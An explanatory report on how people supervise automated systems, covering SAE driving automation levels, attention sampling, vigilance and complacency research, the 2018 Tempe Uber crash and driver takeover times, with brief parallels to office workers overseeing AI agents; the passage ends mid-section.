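# Managing the attention of people who supervise automated systems, in vehicles and home offices

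## What it means to supervise a machine

Supervisory control means overseeing a machine that does a task itself, and intervening when needed. An office worker might do this twice in one day. In the morning she answers e-mail in a car that drives itself along a motorway, and she has to take the wheel if the car signals that it cannot continue. In the afternoon she writes a report at her kitchen table while an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks and only sometimes requests human approval) processes a month of invoices. If it starts to pay the wrong supplier, she has to catch the mistake. In both cases she is responsible for at least part of the result, while most of her attention is on something else.

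Supervising automation used to be a problem mainly for specialists in cockpits and industrial control rooms. Cars have brought it to consumers, according to *AttDrive*, a description by the Austrian research funding agency FFG of a project running from 2024 to 2027. Professional operators follow procedures, but drivers, according to the same description, must mostly decide alone when, how often and for how long to check on the automation.

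Attention is the mind's selection of some things to work on at the expense of others. A driver who is working in the car can give it to her inbox or to the road, but not fully to both. Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. On the motorway, that means seeing the lorry ahead, realising that it is braking and expecting the gap to close. A supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing is out of the loop. A driver who looks up from a laptop sees the road at once, but she takes longer to work out which cars matter.

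### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a short paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why this role is hard. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to automate the operator away. But designers also make errors, which later cause operating problems. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. The operator must still monitor the system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not running correctly.

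Bainbridge wrote that automation, by "taking away the easy parts" of a task, can make the rest more difficult, a line that Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes. One reason is that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, as Bainbridge noted in a passage that Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) reproduces for pilots. An operator who handles the process only twice a year, on the two worst days, loses the feel for it that daily practice would maintain. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared to take over when it fails.

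*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later restatement of Bainbridge's argument, explains that even monitoring requires skill, because unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

This argument applies to cars with little change. A motorway system drives the long, dull stretches, where a driver would get easy practice, and returns control at a crash scene or when it malfunctions. If anything, the driver is worse prepared than the operators Bainbridge described, who were trained to run their plant. But the argument concerns the work that automation leaves to people, and does not show that automation raises the total number of accidents. A system that rarely fails could still be safer overall than an unaided human driver, even if the person supervising it handles each failure badly.

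### Eyes, hands and the six levels

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Engineers define the levels by how the system and the human divide the work. For supervisors, it is more useful to think of each level in terms of what they must do with their eyes and hands.

| Level | What the system does | The human's eyes | The human's hands |
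|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or brake in an emergency | On the road | On the wheel |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | On the road | On the wheel |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | On the road throughout | On the wheel, or off it where the system and the law allow |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Free until the car requests a takeover | Usually free until then |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, and copes if nobody responds | Free | Free |
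| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Free | Free |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Level 3 and above perform the complete driving task. It classifies Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support". CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) welcomed this label because it keeps people from thinking of such cars as automated.

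Whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel doesn't determine whether they must supervise the car. General Motors and Ford sell Level 2 systems that allow hands-free driving, while mainland China prohibits it at both Level 2 and Level 3, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Drivers therefore can't tell from the word "hands-free" in an advertisement whether they may read e-mail.

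The driver is responsible for noticing trouble until Level 3, when the system takes over that job. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the American carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says a Level 2 driver must stand ready to take control "with or without warning". The driver may get no warning because a system cannot warn of something it has not detected. In October 2025 a Changan saloon in assisted-driving mode ran into a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named over-reliance on the system and distracted driving as the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

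At Level 3, the system must detect that it is reaching its limits and issue a takeover request, a signal that the human must resume driving. Until then, the driver may do some things other than drive. Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system, needed a clear view of the driver's face to stay on. In *Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot L3 Is Super Smooth (but Limited) Hands-Free Driving*, Jerry Perez (2022) found on a test track that a driver could turn to watch a film on the dashboard screen but could not nap or climb into the back. If the driver ignored a request, the car came to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on.

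Level 2 therefore requires the driver to watch continuously, while Level 3 requires the driver to take over quickly and competently after attending to something else. A person could be good at one and bad at the other. Legal responsibility divides in roughly the same way. The driver remains responsible at Level 2, and S&P Global assigns liability at Level 3 to the manufacturer, although legal writers have called liability in a Level 3 crash murky.

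### What was on sale in 2026

Almost every assisted-driving system on the market in early 2026 was Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions by July, according to an official figure in Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Level 3 was shrinking in the places where it had first gone on sale.

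Mercedes-Benz offered its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022, at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic and later at up to 95 km/h. It was also the only carmaker to bring Level 3 to the United States, where the system worked at up to about 64 km/h, in daylight and good weather, on approved motorways. Mercedes-Benz has since halted the US programme and left the system out of the revised S-Class and EQS. BMW is discontinuing its own Level 3 option in the revised 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its project in 2025. The German systems were expensive, at €6,000 to €7,000 according to S&P Global, and they repeatedly switched themselves off.

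In November 2026, German regulators approved MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Mercedes-Benz system that gives point-to-point assistance through city traffic, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to get it in December. *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval for Level 2 point-to-point* (2026) notes that it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must still pay attention. The same month, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, a Czech account of his remarks, also reports the company's statements earlier in the year that a new Level 3 system, capable of 130 km/h, is still in development, though without a date. Jeff Perez therefore probably goes too far in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* when he concludes from Burzer's remarks that the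 company will skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030.

Other carmakers are still working toward eyes-off systems. Ford plans one for certain highways in 2028, at extra cost, on a new family of cheaper electric vehicles, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). General Motors plans an eyes-off Cadillac for the same year. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and the other to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, as UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system* reports. The Beijing model's pilot fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026. Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in China in the second half of 2027.

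### Is the handover workable?

Carmakers want Level 3 because they can charge drivers for the time it frees. A GM executive quoted in AP's *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* lists looking at a laptop and taking a meeting among the things a driver could do. Zheng Yali of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, calls Level 3 the necessary route to selling automated passenger cars in volume, according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026).

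Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz' Claims To Have Level 3 Automated Driving* argues that people are bad at taking over from a machine that has been doing most of the work, and that Level 3 could be worse than Level 2 because it invites them to stop paying attention before they have to take over. The article also criticizes the fallback, in which the car stops in its own lane with its hazard lights flashing, because this makes it an obstacle for everyone behind it.

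Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters that the system has to detect that it needs a human, give the warning, and then keep driving until the human is ready, which he put at "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". In six seconds a car travels 100 metres at 60 km/h and about 217 metres at 130 km/h, and it has to drive competently for that whole distance in the same conditions that required a human. The low speed limits that made this handover easier to manage also made the product hardly worth buying, which partly explains the market's trouble.

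A car that can drive itself for as long as a distracted person might need to take over, and stop somewhere safe if nobody responds, is nearly Level 4. If it can't do both, the driver was never really free to look away. Smith concludes that Level 4 within a useful set of conditions makes more sense for regulators. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, reached a similar view. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that Anderson denied in October that GM is developing Level 3. In Anderson's account, the SAE scale makes a sharp distinction look gradual. A system either needs a human ready to take over or it doesn't, and GM intends to build one that doesn't.

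Dropping the label will not remove every handover. According to reports when GM announced its system in 2025, people would still drive the off-ramps and complicated city streets. But the car can detect a motorway exit well in advance, and a driver who misses it only loses some time. Unplanned requests to take over are harder. Level 3 sold badly at 60 km/h, but that is not evidence that drivers failed to respond to these requests. Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave weak demand and high cost as their reasons for pulling back, and S&P Global concluded that the early systems worked technically.

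### Four supervisors

Drivers are among many people who now supervise automated systems. It is useful to distinguish four cases because the time to respond and the consequences of missing a problem differ so much between them.

At Level 2, the time a private driver has to intervene depends on the road, and it may be only a second or two, with no warning. At Level 3, the driver receives a request to take over and then has some seconds to respond. At either level, failing to respond can kill someone. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that investigators had not confirmed the system was active. Nobody selects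 private drivers for the job of supervising, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, observes that the older people who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

A paid test driver, or safety driver, has the same few seconds to react as any other driver supervising an automated car, and a miss is just as dangerous. California requires a safety driver in every car of Tesla's robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*. But watching is the safety driver's whole job, with no e-mail to answer, and an employer can provide training, limit shifts and check performance. Even these conditions may not be enough to keep someone alert hour after hour.

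How much time a remote operator of driverless vehicles has to respond depends on whether the job is remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and the operator gives it guidance, such as which way to go around an obstruction. The vehicle can often stand still until the answer comes, so a slow reply mostly just delays the trip and blocks a lane, although bad advice could do real harm. In remote driving, the operator performs the whole driving task and has only the few seconds a driver in the vehicle would have, minus the delay in the data link.

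A desk worker who supervises software usually has the most time to intervene and faces the least physical danger. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software blog's rereading of Bainbridge, finds the pattern she described in 1983 again in offices where AI agents do the work and a human monitors it and may step in. The worker has until the next step that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deleted file, which may be an hour away or already past. Failures can also take longer to notice than in a car. A driver learns of one at the moment of impact, while a worker overseeing invoices may learn of one three weeks later, when a supplier telephones to ask about the money.

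## How people watch a machine that rarely fails

A driver who answers e-mail in a self-driving car looks up at the road for a second or so at a time. Between glances, she relies on memory and guesses what the other cars are doing. An office worker who checks on an AI agent between paragraphs of a report does much the same. Researchers therefore treat watching as a form of sampling. What a supervisor misses depends on how often she looks and how much she notices when she does.

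### Glances as samples

In 1964, the human factors researcher John Senders proposed the classic rule for how often to look at an instrument, borrowing it from communications engineering. Reconstructing a fluctuating signal from separate readings takes at least two readings for every cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If the signal has a bandwidth of W, meaning no frequency above W cycles a second, the observer has to look 2W times a second. A needle that swings back and forth at most once every four seconds has a W of 0.25 and needs a look every two seconds, while one that takes at least a minute to swing back and forth needs a look only every 30 seconds.

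Senders had people watch several dials at once, a task researchers have since reused to test software that guides attention. People looked more often at the dials that changed faster, but they still looked at those too little and at the slow ones more than they needed to.

A car under manual control drifts and needs constant correction. Lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so its position, which the driver has to check, changes more slowly. By Senders' rule the driver can look less often, and for checking lane position this is correct. But the rule applies to signals that vary smoothly within a known range. A broken-down lorry that the sensors miss isn't part of that signal, and the driver can't anticipate it from her earlier glances.

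For sudden failures, a more useful measure is how late the driver notices. Suppose she glances up briefly every 6 seconds and a failure is equally likely at any moment. She will notice it 3 seconds late on average, and 6 seconds late at worst. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 108 metres in 3 seconds and 217 metres in 6, all before she can start to work out what is wrong and act.

Irregular glances make the mean delay longer, even if the average gap stays the same, because a random failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The mean delay is the average of the squared gaps divided by twice the average gap. If the driver alternates between gaps of 2 seconds and 10 seconds, the average gap is still 6 seconds, but the mean delay rises to 4.3 seconds, or about 156 metres. A few long looks at her screen can therefore endanger a driver who usually checks the road often.

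How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. If looking up helps only within 2 seconds of the hazard appearing, a driver who glances up every 6 seconds will catch it only one time in three.

### Why expectancy falls

People don't time their glances with a stopwatch. The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed largely from work with pilots, describes what draws the eyes to one place over another. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, with a weight on each term, the chance that a person looks at a place is:

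P = salience − effort + expectancy + value

For a driver with a laptop, the road is salient when brake lights flash ahead. Effort is the work of looking up and refocusing. Expectancy is how often she expects something new on the road, and value is how much it matters if she misses it. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes salience and effort as nuisances that can pull attention away from where it should go. A well-calibrated person relies on expectancy and value to decide where to look.

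Expectancy comes mostly from experience. If the driver looked up 500 times last week and never had to do anything, she has little reason to expect that she'll have to act the next time she looks. Catching a failure is still as valuable as before, and in principle that should keep her looking. But every trip shows her how rarely she needs to act, while she has only read about crashes.

It can even be rational to look less. The engineer Thomas Sheridan asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample when looking has a cost, and a simplified version of the problem shows what happens as failures become rare. Say that each look costs an amount c in lost work, failures arrive at a rate of λ a second, and each second of delay in noticing one costs k. Looking every T seconds then has an average cost per second of

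c/T + λkT/2

and the cheapest interval is

T = √(2c/λk)

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes 10 times longer. A supervisor who used to look every 3 seconds should look every 30, and she will notice the average failure 15 seconds late instead of 1.5. The total harm from late detection still falls to a tenth of what it was, because failures are so much rarer. This is close to Bainbridge's irony that a better machine can be safer overall while its supervisor handles each remaining failure worse.

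The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily with delay, which is reasonable for an AI agent that keeps paying the wrong supplier. On the road, a delay may do no harm for a second or two and then kill someone, so the formula can't justify long looks away at Level 2, where the driver isn't guaranteed a warning.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A supervisor can miss a failure because her ability to detect one has declined over a long watch, because the job demands so little that she becomes drowsy, or because she believes nothing will go wrong. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a rest break may restore a tired observer's ability to detect failures, but it won't help someone who is wide awake and thinks the car doesn't need supervision.

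The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. The task simulated a radar operator's search for faint echoes. People missed more double steps after the first half-hour, although they had nothing else to do. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found a similar decline during a 40-minute automated drive in a simulator. People watching for hazards detected fewer and reacted more slowly as time passed. They also rated the watching as hard work, which suggests that boredom alone does not explain the decline.

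Mental underload occurs when a task demands too little to keep a person alert. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of it on a test track in Stuttgart. The 23 participants, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, travelled in a prototype Volkswagen Golf around a 2 km loop, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves. Each person spent 17 minutes driving manually, 17 supervising at Level 2 and 17 at Level 3, in varying order. At Level 2, the researchers told participants to watch constantly and step in if the system failed. At Level 3, they told them that the car would ask them in advance to take over.

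Participants rated their workload and sleepiness after each ride, and the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical rhythms through the scalp. More theta activity (4 to 8 cycles a second) at the front of the head usually goes with higher mental workload, and more alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles) with fatigue.

Participants reported the lowest workload at Level 3, 11 points below Level 2 and 14 points below manual driving on a standard questionnaire. They also felt sleepier at Level 3 than when driving manually, by 0.8 of a point on the Karolinska sleepiness scale, and their theta and alpha activity changed in the expected directions. The abstract also reports more sleepiness at Level 3 than at Level 2, but for sleepiness and both EEG measures, Level 3 differed significantly only from manual driving, and the effects were small.

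These results suggest that Level 2 gives the driver little rest, since participants found it about as demanding as driving. An earlier study by Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), which Figalová and colleagues cite, found that monitoring an automated car put a higher cognitive load on people than driving it. At Level 3 the problem is closer to drowsiness. But the participants in Stuttgart were on a monotonous track with no work to do, and a driver with a full inbox might stay more alert, though she would be looking at the inbox.

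Excess trust, meaning more trust than a machine's abilities justify, leads to poor monitoring, which researchers often call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people carried out two manual tasks while an automated system monitored a set of gauges for them. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the automation did it well. Complacency therefore seems to require both constant reliability and another task to do, and working in an automated car typically involves both.

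The US National Transportation Safety Board drew on this research when it investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

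### Where drivers look

Eye trackers can show whether drivers watch the road less when the car drives. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, recorded the gaze of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator built around a Peugeot 308 with a 180-degree screen. The drivers travelled on country roads, through roadworks and in a motorway traffic jam, and they handed control to the car and took it back several times. Unlike participants in most earlier studies, they had no side task.

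When the car took over, the drivers did not significantly reduce the share of time they spent looking through the windscreen. They looked at the speedometer about a third as much as in manual driving, and at a tablet mounted in the car about 60 percent more. The tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings, so a driver who looked at it was arguably supervising the car, although the paper at times describes it as a secondary task.

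People behave differently when they have other things to do, such as answering e-mail. In a study on public roads by Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), cited by Cai and colleagues, such drivers directed 41.2 percent of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4 percent during manual driving. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but together they suggest that side tasks draw drivers' eyes from the road more than automation does.

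The simulator study gives weaker evidence about trust. Each driver rated trust in the system from 1 to 7 at the end of the session. The study reports that drivers with more trust looked longer at the tablet during automated driving. But its regression shows a U-shaped relationship, with almost no linear effect and a positive squared term, so drivers with unusually low trust also looked at the tablet longer. Trust did not predict how long drivers looked at the road in any mode. Because the study collected only one rating per driver and tested dozens of coefficients, it can't show that trust caused anyone to look away.

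Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, used recordings made on real roads by more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles between February 2022 and February 2023. Employees drove these cars to work and for leisure as well as for tests. The analysis covered 27,676 stretches of touchscreen use, with a median length of about 11 seconds, from 7,511 trips. Drivers took longer glances into the car when Level 2 automation (lane centring and adaptive cruise control) was on, and shorter ones at higher speeds.

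Drivers decide when to switch these systems on, and may do so on quiet roads, where longer glances are safer anyway. The recordings carry no personal information, so they can't show whether any one driver changed over the year.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) followed 20 drivers in Massachusetts who were lent cars, half of whom got a Volvo with lane centring. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is a small group, but falling expectancy would produce a change in this direction. A single simulator session with a driver who is new to the system therefore probably underestimates how much people look away once they are used to it.

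### Drivers as optimal supervisors

Jokinen and colleagues used the existing Mercedes-Benz data to test a computer model of a driver who looks back and forth between the road and a screen. The model treats her as an optimal supervisor of both tasks, who makes the best choices she can with imperfect eyesight, steering and sense of time. The researchers mean that people who look away adapt sensibly to the conditions, not that looking away is wise.

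The model has three parts, each of which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One drives the car, another searches for an item on the in-car screen, and the third, a supervisor, selects which of the two can use the eyes. The researchers set the speed limit, the shape of the road, the number of items on the screen and whether lane centring is on. They also set the human limits, including a 0.2-second delay each time the eyes move between road and screen.

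While the simulated driver looks at the screen, she keeps an estimate of where the car is, and her uncertainty about it grows. At every step of 0.1 seconds, the model updates the uncertainty u as follows:

u(new) = √(u² + p² + t²)

Here p stands for noise in the car's movement and t for error in the driver's sense of time. If both stay constant, uncertainty grows roughly with the square root of the time spent looking away, so a glance that lasts four times as long roughly doubles it.

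The driving part of the model receives a penalty for every step the car spends off the road, and it has learned that high uncertainty tends to lead to this penalty. Its estimate of how well the drive will go therefore drops during a glance at the screen. The supervisor compares this estimate with the one for the search task, and moves the eyes back to the road when another moment on the screen is no longer worth the risk. With lane centring on, the driving estimate drops more slowly, so the eyes stay on the screen longer. The model also produces shorter glances in curves and at high speed.

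The researchers adjusted the model's noise settings to fit a simulator experiment in which people searched a screen of 6 or 9 items while driving at 60 or 120 km/h. The model's R² (1 means it accounts for all the variation between conditions) was 0.93 for search time, 0.89 for glance length, 0.77 for the number of glances and 0.53 for how far the car strayed from its line. They then applied the same settings to the Mercedes-Benz data and got an R² of 0.97 for glance length.

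That last figure comes from only six averages (three speed ranges, each with lane centring on and off), so it is less impressive than it looks. The model also predicted glances that were too long with lane centring and too short without it, and its typical error was 1.7, compared with 0.11 for glance length in the simulator. It reproduces the pattern better than the actual durations. Still, it got the direction of both effects right without being tuned to the road data.

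The model explains longer glances without assuming that drivers are lazy or ignorant. Even a driver who understands lane centring perfectly would look away for longer. But the simulated road has no other traffic, so nothing ever stops in the lane ahead, and the only penalties are for leaving the road or driving at the wrong speed. The model can therefore predict how long a driver will look away, but not whether that is safe.

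### A paid supervisor in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its operator was a trained employee whose main duty was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

A camera inside the car recorded where she looked. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. The final look began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted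 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the response to the operator. The car did not alert the operator until that second was over. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

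The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for this crash. The operator had taken out the phone before the drive started, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue and attributed her long distraction to automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Earlier on the same trip, the car had sounded an alert before handing back control, and she took over 3 seconds later. Experiences like that may lead an operator to expect an alert whenever she needs to take over, but the car did not alert her in time to avoid hitting Herzberg.

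Uber banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Their three weeks of training included motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalking pedestrians. But the company hardly checked whether operators followed the rules. Managers usually looked at the camera footage only after someone had reported a colleague, and investigators found no sign that they had ever reviewed this operator's. The few checks they made caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, which should have worried them.

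Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more test vehicles but meant the driver had to look away from the road to log events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second operator could have spotted Herzberg and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

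Uber also lacked a safety manager and a formal safety plan. It allowed operators to drive for up to 10 hours and required a break only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving. After the crash it brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift with a break after 2, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The case shows that pay, training and clear rules aren't enough to keep someone watching if nobody checks that they are.

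### Calibrated attention

If looking less at a reliable machine is partly rational, constant attention is not a very useful standard for supervisors. *Trust in Automation*, by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), offers a better starting point. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little ignore it when it could help them.

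Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely changes in trust follow changes in the machine's capability. Specificity is how far a person trusts particular functions at particular times, rather than the car as a whole. A driver who relies on lane centring on a dry motorway but watches closely at roadworks has trust with high resolution and specificity.

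Calibrated attention applies this idea to how people watch a machine. It means watching as closely as the machine's actual likelihood of failure and the seriousness of a failure warrant. The definition includes seriousness because trust alone doesn't determine how closely to watch. A driver can correctly believe that her Level 2 car almost never fails and still need to watch it constantly, because one missed failure could kill someone. A worker who reads every line an AI agent writes watches too closely if she could undo any mistake with one click.

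Experience is a poor guide to rare failures. If a car fails dangerously once in 1,000 trips, a driver who makes 400 trips a year has a 67 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 400) of seeing no failure in the first year. If the car fails once in 100,000 trips, the chance is 99.6 percent. Most owners of either car will have a year without failures, and they need other information to tell which car they own, although one is 100 times more dangerous.

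An uncertainty display shows how confident the automation is at a given moment, so that a driver can look up more when confidence drops. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) tested one in a simulator with snowy conditions. Drivers who had the display spent more time looking away from the road, but took control faster when they needed to. They saved their attention for the moments that required it, which is what calibrated attention should look like.

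Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) reached a similar result in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. Drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain kept a larger safety margin when it failed. Both experiments took place in simulators, with uncertainty signals the researchers had designed to be informative. On a real road, drivers would probably learn to ignore a display that often signals uncertainty when nothing is wrong.

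Drivers also have to see the display. In Tempe, the software kept changing its label for Herzberg for about four seconds before it recognised the emergency, and a display could in principle have turned that into a warning. But the operator was looking at her phone, so the warning would have needed sound or vibration. Some failures also produce no uncertainty to display. The Changan saloon that hit a broken-down trailer in Jiangxi had not detected the trailer.

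## Takeover requests and the time they allow

At Level 3, the driver does not have to watch the road continuously, because the car is meant to alert her when she needs to take over. Taking over is difficult, because she has only a short time, set by the car, to stop e-mailing, work out what is happening on the road and start driving.

### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is writing an e-mail while her car drives itself at 130 km/h, and the car detects that the lane markings end 361 metres ahead, 10 seconds away. It sounds a chime and clears the e-mail from the dashboard screen. About a second later she looks up and reaches for the wheel. Three seconds after the chime she makes her first deliberate steering movement, and the automation switches off. She drifts towards the next lane, steers back, checks her mirrors and follows the car in front.

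Suppose a car issues a takeover request 10 seconds before its automation can no longer handle the situation. Those 10 seconds are the driver's time budget. If she makes her first deliberate control action 3 seconds after the request, her takeover time is 3 seconds, and she has 7 seconds left to deal with whatever prompted the request. Takeover quality is how well she drives once she has control.

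Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the end as the moment when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Some experiments stop timing earlier, when the driver puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button, so their times aren't strictly comparable.

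Takeover quality is harder to measure, and the same review found 38 indicators in use and no agreed standard. A common one is time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A driver 50 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it by 10 metres a second has a time-to-collision of 5 seconds. Researchers often record the lowest value during a takeover and treat a higher minimum as safer. But a driver can keep the value high by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind.

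Drivers can react quickly to a takeover request and still drive poorly at first, because moving the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex, while understanding the traffic takes longer. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British Department for Transport, found that drivers look up and move their hands and feet at about the same time. They may then drift across lane boundaries in the first few seconds of control.

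*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. The paper's computer model of the driver includes an imprecise sense of distance, a strong aversion to objects that grow quickly in view, and a delay between deciding and acting. A driver with those limits can brake promptly but too lightly because she has misjudged the gap.

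Drivers may take much longer to drive steadily again. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, switched off the automation in a simulator when drivers had been looking away from the road. They found that the drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, which is longer than any time budget in common use.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 129 studies. The mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues relied on these figures instead of pooling the data again, because they saw little to gain from re-estimating effects already measured in earlier reviews.

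Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

Traffic also affects how long drivers need to take over. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results the 2026 review tabulates, gave drivers 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. Young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Taking over may therefore be easier for a busy driver on an empty road than for an idle driver on a crowded one, at least if the busy driver's task leaves her eyes free.

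The time budget also changes the takeover time. The table shows five experiments from the review: Gold and colleagues (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024).

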